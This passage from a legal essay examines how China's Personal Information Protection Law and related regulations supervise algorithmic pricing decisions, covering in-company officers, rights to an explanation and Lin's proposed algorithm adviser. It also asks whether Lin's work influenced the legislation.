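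Article 58 of the PIPL requires a very large platform to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise its protection of personal information. Li's scheme has no such body. It is less dependent on the company than an employee would be, but probably has less access to the engineers' daily work. The body and the officer could complement each other if the officer could take an unresolved problem to the outside members, but Article 58 does not provide for this.

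Separate regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, require a company with personal information on more than ten million people to have a data security officer, who may report directly to the authorities. But the officer must be a member of the company's management, which could create the kind of conflict of interest that European law forbids. The officer's role also concerns security, so it may not cover unfair prices calculated from well-protected data.

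Wang Menglu describes Chinese regulation of algorithmic decisions as spanning many areas of law. A large platform can therefore have one officer for personal information, another for data security and a body of outsiders, each responsible for part of the same pricing system. Lin's adviser might have combined these tasks. Since October 2025 China has also had a recommended national standard on the security of automated decisions that use personal information. Companies do not have to follow it unless another rule or a contract requires it.

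If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, the third paragraph of Article 24 also allows that person to demand an explanation and to refuse a decision made by automated means alone. This is more generous than Li's plan, which would let the company limit its explanations to officials.

Chinese courts have had trouble applying the provision. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), who work at a district court in Shanghai, argue in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* ("Judicial development and review of the rules on explaining algorithms") that it is too vague and leaves judges without a consistent method. They propose that courts consider whether the effect was major, whether the content of the explanation was lawful and reasonable, and whether its level of detail suited the setting. Ordinary civil liability would then apply.

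The right's scope depends heavily on the word "major". Niu Binbin and Chen Yongbo (2024), in *自动化决策权利对抗体系的完善* ("Improving the system of rights against automated decisions"), limit it to a real negative effect on a person's rights and duties. They also criticise Article 24 for its lack of procedural remedies. On their reading, a customer like Liu Quan probably could not demand an explanation of a small difference in a delivery fee. The ban on unreasonable price differences has no such threshold, so the company might be breaking the law without any customer having the right to investigate. Someone with access to the system would have to look for the violation, and in a large company the obvious person is the officer under Article 52.

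### The question of influence

Chinese law therefore has much in common with what is known of Lin's design. It provides for a supervisor inside the company, an assessment before the algorithm is used, and public authorities with power over both. It does not require the supervisor to have technical knowledge of algorithms or protect the supervisor from the employer, and it does not establish Li's algorithm adviser as a legal post.

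None of this shows that the legislators took anything from Lin, and no available source documents it. The GDPR, with its data protection officer, had already applied for a year when Lin's article appeared. In 2018, Han Kun asked how the European officer compared with posts in China, and its list of posts included the 个人信息保护负责人, the title that Article 52 later used. That title was therefore in circulation before Lin wrote, as was the option to avoid personalised results, which Li quotes from Article 18 of the 2018 E-Commerce Law.

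Zhang and Ge (2019) tried to influence the law directly by writing a proposed statute, *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, as a reference for the legislature. The draft shows only what they intended. Showing that it or Lin's article affected the law would require a record from the drafting process, or at least distinctive wording that reappeared in the law.

Lin has since turned to AI legislation in general. In *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The basic path of AI legislation"), Lin (2024) argues against building an AI law around risk management, because risks are hard to assess and classify and this approach lets harm happen. Lin proposes a law with two roles instead. As a law for science, it would respect researchers' autonomy, make ethics part of their work and remove institutional barriers. As a law for applications, it would create new rights and let regulators adjust the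 rules through experiments such as regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under supervision. The abstract does not mention the data activity adviser, and its "dual" structure refers to the functions of the law, whereas the 2019 article used the term for supervision. The interest in new rights is also a change from the 2019 article, which centred on a supervisor. Lin need not have given up the adviser, since a regulator running a sandbox would still need someone in the company who could report reliably on the system.

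The legislature could still take up the idea. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* ("AI legislation in China: from guarding against risk to seeking a fit"), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (June 2026), reports that China has committed to more research on AI legislation and to drafting a law. Like Lin, the essay warns against organising the law around a list of risks.
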